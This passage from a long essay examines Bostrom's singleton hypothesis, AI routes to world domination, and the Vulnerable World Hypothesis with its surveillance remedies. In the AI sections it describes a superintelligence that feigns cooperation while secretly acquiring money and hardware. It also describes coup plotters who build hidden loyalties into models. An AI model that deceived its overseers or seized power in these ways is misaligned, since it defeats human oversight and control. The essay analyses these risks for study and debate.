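In this model, a singleton is more likely than not to form whenever its yearly chance is higher than that of extinction. Bostrom's opinion would then be a prediction about which comes first. He had taken a similar view of the future before he wrote about singletons, suggesting in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) that civilizations like ours may have only a few long-term "tracks" open to them, and listing annihilation as a plausible one. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *The Future of the Super-Cancer of the Biosphere*, likewise note that their projection of a world state becomes moot if people destroy the conditions for their own existence. History is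 little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case of it.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the annual chance of a singleton forming is constant. If that chance starts at 0.2% but falls by 1% of its current value each year, perhaps because colonies are spreading through space, the probability that a singleton ever forms is only about 18%, even without extinction. A new technology could also raise the chance sharply for a few decades, and most of the probability of a singleton forming would then lie in those decades.

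The hypothesis is also only that a singleton will form, and singletons might break up. Leaving extinction aside, if a singleton has a 1% chance of dissolving each year, it lasts 100 years on average. With an average gap of 500 years before the next one, the world is in a singleton only about a sixth of the time. If singletons had the same median lifespan as Taagepera's large states, 130 years, the share would be a little over a quarter. In both cases the hypothesis is certainly true, even though the world has several independent powers for most of the future.

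### Expecting a singleton and wanting one

Wendt calls his theory progressive only in an explanatory sense, meaning that history has a direction, not that the direction is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practically nobody in the academic debates on world government endorses a centralized one with the coercive powers of a state, and Wendt is something of an outlier for predicting a world state at all. Carneiro expected conquest to play a part in political unification, which is not a reason to want it. The world federalists of the 1940s, by contrast, wanted a world government whether or not history was leading to one.

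Bostrom expected a singleton and saw advantages in a good one, but the expectation of a singleton is no reason to expect a good one. In 2006 he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and the trend does not make a good one more likely. Many of the large states in Taagepera's record began as conquests. Nor does the need for a singleton show that one will arise. In his 2004 chapter, Bostrom argued that only a singleton could save what people value if evolution threatened it, but he did not claim that evolution would do so, or that people would create a singleton in time.

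The forecast depends partly on what people want. Two of Bostrom's four reasons for it, growing demand and the response to disasters, hold only if enough people come to believe that a singleton would be better than the alternatives. If they expect a bad singleton, they may resist it, and he says that would make the hypothesis less likely to be true.

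## How artificial intelligence could produce a singleton

If the historical trend continues, it leads to a single state only after more than a thousand years. A much earlier singleton would need another cause, and the one Bostrom wrote about most was artificial intelligence. One project or machine might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. A small group might use AI to seize power. Or states might agree to a common authority because AI had made promises easier to check and harder to break.

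### A lead that nobody can close

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described how an uploaded human mind might take over. Its engineers run it faster, give it more hardware and streamline its design. Past a certain point the upload can work out its own improvements, and each smarter version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everyone else stays at roughly human level, and it could then prevent anybody else from uploading. A badly programmed superintelligence might take over in a similar way. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

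In 2002 Bostrom treated these only as ways for the future to go wrong. In his 2006 note, he presented a decisive lead in AI as a plausible route to a singleton, good or bad. He wrote that the leader could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies essential for its own security. The leader might not need to conquer its rivals, because it would have little to fear from them if it could stop their most dangerous research.

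Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might be an AI system rather than the people who built it. In Bostrom's scenario, programmers build a system that can improve itself with their help, and it eventually becomes better than they are at designing AI. It then prepares in secret, appearing cooperative while it acquires money, hardware and access to the internet. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom warned readers not to focus on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any he could think of.

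Bostrom argues that the chance of a decisive lead depends largely on the length of the "takeoff", the time machines need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it lasts decades, many projects will probably go through it at the same time. To gauge typical leads, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The leading superpower was ahead of the other by roughly 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months.

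Even a takeoff lasting a year might produce a single winner. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. But KatjaGrace pointed out in the online reading group on the book that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the leader.

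### How much a six-month lead is worth

Whether AI produces a singleton depends on how long the leader's lead is compared with the speed of progress. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether advanced AI would leave one dominant power or several, likewise compares how quickly the first power-seeking system gains power with the delay before the second one appears. If capability doubles every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead on the same path, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's.

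| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | Lead needed for a thousandfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10 years |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 3 years |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | about 4,100 | 10 months |

The middle row uses a measured rate. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On the same trend, a laboratory six months behind would have a model with a time horizon of about eight and a half hours.

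The doubling time seems fairly reliable. METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, although it is an estimate, sometimes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would put the six-month ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but an error that affects two laboratories equally cancels out of the ratio between them. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

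In the table, the lead stays fixed while progress speeds up, which may be unrealistic. If AI made everything ten times as fast, including copying a rival's ideas, a six-month lead would shrink to about 18 days and the ratio would stay the same. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if AI speeds up invention more than imitation.

### Why capability is not yet power

A model with three times the time horizon does not make its owner three times as strong, because developing weapons also takes work in laboratories, factories and test ranges. If half the time needed to develop a weapon goes into thinking and half into building and testing, an AI that does the thinking 3.2 times as fast cuts the total time by about a third. An AI that does it 64 times as fast cuts the total by slightly less than half, and no further increase in speed can cut it by more than half.

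Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to automate manufacturing too. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones, so that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would be far larger than the others. If two economies start equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. But that gap assumes the slower country never gets the robots. If it follows the same path six months later, the leader is only 14% ahead. Factories double more slowly than software improves, so a six-month lead produces a smaller advantage in output than in software.

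The leader's starting size also matters. Paul Christiano argued in the KatjaGrace discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. A company that spent 50 billion dollars would need only a fiftieth of those gains to produce as much, so the growth of the largest AI companies has weakened this argument. Christiano also thought governments would probably confiscate the assets of a firm that became economically dominant. He was more worried about a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research suddenly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

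Rivals can also combine. If four rivals each have a third of the leader's capability and pool it, together they have more than the leader.

Some historical conquests look like exceptions to this. One participant in the same discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that disease had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting AI progress, answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

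So power may depend less on the overall ratio of AI capability between countries than on whether the leading AI passes particular thresholds. A country whose AI is three times as capable as its rival's gains little from it in a war if the rival can still launch a thousand warheads. The same ratio could be decisive if the better AI can find every submarine or disable the system that gives the launch order.

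### The argument about sudden takeoff

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated these questions in 2008 on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected one system in a single laboratory to improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. His main evidence was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had produced science and cities. He argued that a machine able to redesign its own mind would have an advantage no company or country had ever had, because its improvements would also make it better at improving itself.

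Hanson thought machine minds might make the world economy double in a month or less, but he expected the growth to be spread over many firms and countries, as in the Industrial Revolution. In his view, most progress comes from many small innovations, which their makers trade, sell or lose to imitators. He had also argued in 1998 that improvement gets harder as the easy steps run out. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the progress of computer chips, because the design problems had become harder too.

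In Bostrom's 2014 formula, the rate at which a system improves is the effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the system supplies all the effort and the difficulty rises in step with its ability, the two cancel out and it improves by a constant amount each month. If that amount is one unit, a leader six months ahead is at 12 when its follower is at 6, and later at 60 when its follower is at 54, so the ratio of their abilities falls from 2 towards 1. If the difficulty stays constant, ability grows exponentially and the ratio does not change.

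In the third case, the difficulty falls as ability rises. In Bostrom's example, a system's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, when the system's own work starts adding to that of its makers. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover, ability has grown a thousandfold. Suppose a second project follows the same curve six months later. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. A year later it is 2.3 times as capable, and just before the 18 months end, about 260 times. A lead that is small for most of the race can therefore become decisive near the end. Bostrom meant the curve as an illustration and noted that physical limits would stop it.

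Many people take Hanson's side of the argument without ruling out rapid progress. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the usual form of this view, which holds that sudden jumps in technology are rare, that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that weaker projects will form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo disagreed with the conclusion. He later withdrew part of his case in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which explains that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offers an improved version.

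The idea does not depend on the withdrawn argument. The review describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A technological gap that took 30 years to open in the nineteenth century would open in three years at the slower rate, or in less than four months at the faster. European armies with a few decades' advantage in weapons conquered much of Africa. Gradual progress can therefore still put one side a military generation ahead in a short time. This outcome depends mainly on whether Hanson's other claim is right, that ideas will keep leaking to rivals about as fast as the leader has them.

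### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States had the atomic bomb for 49 months before the Soviet Union did, and no singleton resulted. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons why people in such a position might hold back from creating one. Governments do not usually gamble everything they have, and would not risk losing all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. They follow moral rules, or act as they think a country like theirs should. They are also uncertain what would happen afterwards, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them.

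Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can take power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. Each member can see that they might be excluded next, so many have good reason to defend the existing rules.

These considerations need not restrain a machine. A machine that valued every extra piece of territory equally would be indifferent to the gamble the government refused, and would take it at any better odds. If it were a single unified agent, it would also have no fellow conspirators. Bostrom also expected world conquest to become less destructive. Conquering the world with atomic bombs in 1946 would have meant killing millions of people. A future leader might be able to disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. If that leader then set up a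 fair and representative world government, Bostrom was not sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a country that expects its rival to catch up next year has to use its advantage now or lose it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union for this reason. Alexander thinks that superintelligence would create the same incentive, and that the possibility of a bloodless regime change would add to the temptation. The argument also applies to the weaker side, since a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind next year has to act this year.

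In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first, because it might then lose to the rival or to a machine the rival could not control. They argue that a power that was falling behind would disable the rival's project, by covert sabotage if possible, then by cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. If every power knows this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence first. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

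If they are right, a decisive lead is much less likely than the table of ratios suggests, because rivals do not have to catch up if they can slow the leader down. Two attacks that each delayed the leader by three months would cancel a six-month lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the standoff would last. Surveillance improved by AI might make covert sabotage harder, and projects might become resistant to cyberattack. A missile strike would then be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

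It would also be hard to know when to attack. A missile launch is easy to see, but a research project nearing a breakthrough looks much like one that isn't. A government would therefore risk either waiting too long for proof or starting a war over a rumour.

### A small group seizes power

Bostrom's 2002 paper also considers a machine that does exactly what its owners want. He wrote that if a few people controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, they might set up a repressive world government that reflected only their own peculiar values.

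People who seize power have always needed the help of many others. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because soldiers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of soldiers, officials and programmers, so that a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

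"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state might replace staff and troops with AI systems that obey the head of state and not the law. A company executive might build a hidden loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to every later model it helped design, including models the army eventually bought. Or a few people with sole access to a laboratory's most capable system might use it to plan, hack and develop weapons before anyone outside knew it existed.

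AI would also solve the problem of the hundred conspirators, because a leader with a workforce of completely loyal machines would not have to share power with anyone and so would have nobody to fear. Bostrom treated this as an advantage for a machine acting for itself, but it would help a human who commanded such machines just as much.

Seizing one country does not create a singleton, because other countries could still oppose the group that seized it. The group would need to control a country or company that already had a decisive lead, or one strong enough to gain it afterwards. If there were a 20% chance that somebody gained such a lead, and a 25% chance that a small group would then control it, the chance of a singleton of this kind would be 5%. The two events are probably not independent, because the secrecy that protects a lead from rivals also hides it from legislators and courts.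 A group that had overthrown its own government would also be less likely than an elected government to have the scruples Bostrom listed.

A human takeover may be hard to distinguish from a machine takeover. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that most people would oppose the plotters, so the plotters could not easily use people to supervise their machines. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and an AI with its own goals could then keep that power.

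Giving more people access to the most capable systems, and the right to inspect them, is an obvious safeguard, but it conflicts with the need to keep dangerous tools away from malicious people. The chance that somebody causes a disaster rises with the number of people who can cause one. It might be possible to let many people inspect a system while letting only a few use it for dangerous purposes, but both groups would have to trust whoever decided which purposes were dangerous.

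### States agree

States might also set up a singleton by peaceful agreement if support for one grew, as Bostrom thought possible in 2006. AI could make that agreement easier to enforce.

Better monitoring lets a weaker authority deter states from arming, because the penalty it must impose is smaller. In the payoff table for two states deciding whether to arm, the penalty had to be larger than 1 to make disarming the better choice, assuming that an outside body caught every violator. If it catches a violator only with probability *q*, the penalty must be larger than 1/*q*. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 5, but with a nine-in-ten chance it need only exceed about 1.1.

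AI could also make inspection more acceptable. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would identify targets for American bombs. An AI system could search a country's factories and computers, report only whether it had found a forbidden programme, and keep no other record. Both sides would have to be sure that the system did not secretly serve a particular person or group. Conspirators would try to build one that did, and nobody yet has a dependable way to rule this out.

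Lie detection would also help a shared moral code. In the earlier example of a code whose followers favour one another, followers could detect half of the pretenders, and honest membership became the better choice only once 80% of the population had joined. If followers could detect nine out of ten pretenders, the threshold would fall to about 44%.

States might jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty and make it impossible for any one of them to overrule. A member state can change its mind after an election, but a system with the treaty's terms as its goals could keep to them. The system would be a singleton if it could compel even the strongest member state. If the terms turned out to be wrong, it might also be impossible to correct.

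In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was cautious about such joint projects. Countries had shared the costs of the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project, but neither project had much bearing on who would dominate the world. A country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try, and each partner might use the joint work to advance a secret project at home. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, saying the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

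The prospect of a decisive lead makes such an agreement harder to keep. In the payoff table, a state that armed while its rival disarmed got 4. If arming alone gave it control of the world, worth 40, the expected penalty would have to exceed 37 instead of 1. No inspection system could deter a state from seeking so large a prize unless the authority could also stop a forbidden project before it succeeded.

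### The evidence at the end of 2026

METR's doubling time makes a decisive lead more plausible than slower progress would. So far, it also counts against Hanson's expectation that rising difficulty would hold growth steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the acceleration comes from AI improving AI.

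Machines are improving more slowly at work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Planning a takeover of the world would require a lot of this kind of judgment, with few chances to practise. For now, this makes a small group more likely to take over than a machine acting alone, since people could supply the judgment and leave the programming, hacking and engineering to the machines.

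The most direct evidence for a feedback loop is a METR study from early November which, according to Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Such a speed-up makes a decisive lead more likely if rivals lack the same help. If one laboratory's capability doubled every 3.6 months and another's every 7.2 months, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 1.8 every six months. If all the leading laboratories get a similar boost from their own models, they all move faster and a six-month lead means a larger gap in capability, but no laboratory pulls away for this reason alone.

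Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the testers had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Such secrecy is a sensible way to protect a lead, and it may also keep dangerous methods from spreading. But it would also help a small group inside a laboratory, and it makes agreement harder, because governments can hardly limit AI development they cannot observe.

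More openness makes it less likely that one company's owners will dominate the world, but it may make a flawed superintelligence more likely. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (Bostrom, 2017) favours openness about safety measures and goals, but warns that publishing source code, and possibly scientific results and capabilities, could make the race closer. A laboratory with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on safety and still finish first. If publication cuts the lead to two weeks, the laboratory could lose the race by using any safety method that takes a month.

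Several American companies are near the front, so a sudden change in their order is easier to imagine than one of them leaving all the others behind. However, the companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If that means three to six months, the ratio is between 1.8 and 3.2 at METR's rate. Developers who are behind can narrow such a gap by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is the kind of leakage Hanson expected. The gap is evidence that neither country has a decisive lead today. With a gap of this size, China can still hope to win but may also fear losing, which gives it a reason to consider both sabotage and an agreement.

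People could also give a machine supreme power voluntarily. Some people who work on AI think that humanity will eventually hand over decision-making to superintelligent machines, and perhaps should, while others want humans to stay in charge. Letting a machine do a task such as driving is a much smaller step than letting it govern a society.

A voluntary handover would create a singleton only if everyone handed power to the same system, or to systems that had merged. If the United States and China each put their own machine in charge, there would still be two top powers, perhaps as suspicious of each other as before. Disagreement among people who work on AI also makes a general handover by consent look unlikely in the near future. A single company or government could still go ahead without consent, and it would then be doing what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, even if it did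 not mean to seize power.

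## How the 2019 remedy compares with the singleton

Many routes to a singleton through AI begin with somebody trying to win. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom instead arrived at central control by considering what the world would need to survive its own inventions. He concluded that a general defence would require policing good enough to stop any individual and global governance strong enough to bind any state. Such governance is close to what he had called a singleton in 2006, though a singleton could exist without the policing.

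### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom changes one fact about physics to show how much luck mattered. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines instead that anybody could make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling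 them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the American government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

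The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact statement is that if "technological development continues", "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that will make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default ...", his name for the present world order.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now more than a billion people, and more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic remedies. He thought even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more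 of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom does not argue that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He calls that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a May 2019 WIRED interview, *Technology That Could End Humanity—and How to Stop It*, he summarized the hypothesis as the idea that at some level of technology "civilization gets decimated by default". This summary reduces the hypothesis's exception to the words "by default", but the paper says plainly that the hypothesis does not mean civilization is doomed.

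The exact version of Bostrom's hypothesis requires civilization to leave the default condition "sufficiently", but sets no minimum. In his informal version, only "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented" policing or governance would save civilization. If licensing a few hundred laboratories turned out to be enough, one could say that civilization had sufficiently left the default condition, and the exact hypothesis could still be true. Drastic conclusions therefore depend on the informal version, which is the bolder claim.

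### Anarchy at the top and at the bottom

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
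- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

In international relations theory, "anarchy" means the absence of any government above states. Bostrom's term also covers a degree of anarchy among individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. They can tolerate this because most murderers kill very few people, but they could not if a murderer could kill a million. A singleton by definition ends the anarchy among states, but the definition specifies little about how far it controls individuals.

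### Why the first two responses fall short

Bostrom considers four general responses: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. (He also sorts vulnerabilities into types, which call for different mixtures of the four.)

Bostrom sees little hope in restricting technology across the board. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete stop would mean ending inventive activity nearly everywhere. That is hardly realistic, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more open to giving up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. Joy wanted to go much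 further and limit whole areas of knowledge.

Bostrom also kept his 2002 advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He responds to scientists' common claim that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't. A scientist who had no effect on the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money, he argues, and even a month's delay could matter if the world is at risk until a defence is ready. But delay is no solution if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

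Changing people's motives would do little to stop lone attackers unless it changed nearly everybody's. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilization, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, and 100,000 people are willing. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number needed is between 50,000 and 100,000. The chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 5, or about 6%.

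Changing people's motives is more promising where only a few governments could cause the disaster. Two nuclear rivals would have much less to fear if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. It is less promising where the harm comes from billions of small selfish acts. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a share of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2%, this would prevent the disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures.

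Narrower measures also fail in some cases. Censorship cannot stop other scientists from making the same discovery, and nobody can restrict access to materials as common as glass and metal. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to be caught.

### The freedom tag

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing as the ability to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, even if no punishment would deter them. He illustrates an intensive version with a thought experiment called the High-tech Panopticon.

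In Bostrom's 2019 scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both machines and people check that the officers don't abuse the system.

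Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person per year, a government could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about 1.1 trillion dollars, which was roughly 0.8% of world GDP measured by purchasing power but about 1.2% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system would probably save money overall at that price, because countries could spend less on police, courts and prisons.

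Whether the price is realistic depends largely on how often the system raises false alarms. If each person set off one alarm a year and an officer spent five minutes on each, about 360,000 full-time officers could review them all. With one alarm per person per day, it would take 130 million officers, and the entire budget would pay each only about 8,000 dollars. In a note, Bostrom suggests showing each suspicious clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would vote on whether it needed a closer look. Even at one alarm per person per year, everyone on Earth would have to watch about 100 clips a year. The thought experiment therefore relies on AI that very rarely mistakes innocent behaviour for an attack.

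The system would also have to stop almost every attacker. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 7,700 people. If each of them killed half a million others, nearly 4 billion people would die. If police stopped 99% of them, the remaining 77 attacks would kill about 38 million people, which is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But if a single attack could kill everybody, each attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 73,000 chance of success for humanity to have a 90% chance of surviving all 7,700 attempts.

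Bostrom describes two ways such a system might become politically possible. Surveillance might spread gradually because it is convenient, until universal monitoring was only a small further step. Or a disaster might frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that if several great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is roughly what would happen if the police detained everyone with a 1% chance of attempting an attack. Without such a clear warning, people might never agree to these measures.

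### Binding the states

Policing cannot solve a problem caused by the governments that control the police. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a new technology lets either of two nuclear powers destroy the other without fear of retaliation, which is the kind of unstable crisis that Gubrud feared. Bostrom says effective global governance would make the solution trivial. A world institution would order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then carry out whatever inspections were necessary. It might also keep an arsenal in case a country cheated, much as Russell had proposed in 1945. But the solution is trivial only if the institution already exists, and nobody in Russell's day managed to create one.

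Stronger policing at home could make war between states more likely or more severe. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A world of efficient police states that did not trust one another might be more dangerous than today's.

Some dangers require both remedies. If one malicious use of a biological technique could kill billions of people, every country would have to police its population, including a country whose constitution protected privacy. Bostrom calls a state that refused "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it were admirably governed in other ways. An effective global institution would compel it to comply. Voluntary compliance would probably not be enough. If each of 200 states had an independent 99% chance of complying, the chance that all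 of them did would be 13%.

### Where the word "singleton" went

The word "singleton" appears in the 2019 paper only in the reference list, in the title of the 2006 note. Bostrom cites the note once, when he says that surveillance and global governance could have benefits besides preventing devastation, such as less crime and fewer wars. He does not rely on the note for his main argument.

Bostrom writes instead about "a more unipolar world order", which he never defines. Political scientists usually mean a world with one dominant state. Bostrom seems to mean something wider, because he would accept a system based on either one country's dominance or "powerful multilateral institutions". He says it would be enough for the hypothesis if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire enough emergency. In a note, he adds that such an advantage would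 presumably already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance.

That superpower would be a singleton if it could overrule every rival at any time, even if it chose not to, because a singleton may leave its powers unused. It would not be one if it could get its way only while other countries were frightened enough to cooperate.

Bostrom makes the connection more openly in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter written with Dafoe and Flynn (2016, revised 2018). They worry that a superintelligent machine might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. They suggest that it might be better to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage that it could use to stabilize the world if necessary. They also quote both of a singleton's powers from the 2006 definition. But they treat a singleton and intensive global surveillance as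 alternatives, whereas the 2019 paper says that general protection requires both better policing and better governance.

In 2021 Bostrom and van der Merwe restated the argument in *How vulnerable is the world?*, an article for the magazine *Aeon*. They explicitly define effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity, a singleton. They say this could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or "a highly robust system of inter-state cooperation", and take no position on which is best.

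So Bostrom did come to regard the governance half of his remedy as a singleton. However, this definition leaves out the two powers he required in 2006. It also counts robust cooperation as a singleton, so the remedy again requires one by definition. Whether the 2019 remedy requires a singleton is a real question only under the stricter 2006 definition.

### Leaving the default condition without a singleton

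If every black ball in the next century is a weapon for lone attackers, and every government adopts near-perfect policing to protect its own people, civilization would have dealt with the anarchy among individuals and left the default condition far enough to survive. The great powers would be as independent as they are now, so there would be no singleton. The arrangement could fail if a small country preferred to save the money, or keep its privacy, and leave the problem to others. Its larger neighbours could probably make it comply without governing the whole world.

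Dangers between great powers are harder to remove this way. Ten equally strong states might agree that if one of them builds a forbidden weapon, the other nine will disarm it. No state could resist the other nine, so the treaty could work without a ruler, provided the nine keep their promise and no large group cheats together. A treaty that covers a fixed list of weapons creates no agency with general powers and does not make the world a singleton.

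A fixed list gives no protection against a weapon nobody has thought of yet. The ten states could agree to add new technologies by majority vote and to enforce the result against any member, however strong. They would then have a common procedure for making decisions and enough force to defeat a rebel, which is most of what a singleton needs. They might still lack control over taxes and territory. Bostrom's 2019 argument supports only the capacity to settle disputes in which failure would devastate civilization, and he says this capacity need not extend to many other issues. But a body that could forcibly disarm the world's strongest country could probably also tax it.

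A world without a singleton could therefore protect itself against the dangers it already knows about, but protecting itself against whatever people invent next comes much closer to requiring a singleton.

### A singleton that cannot stop one person

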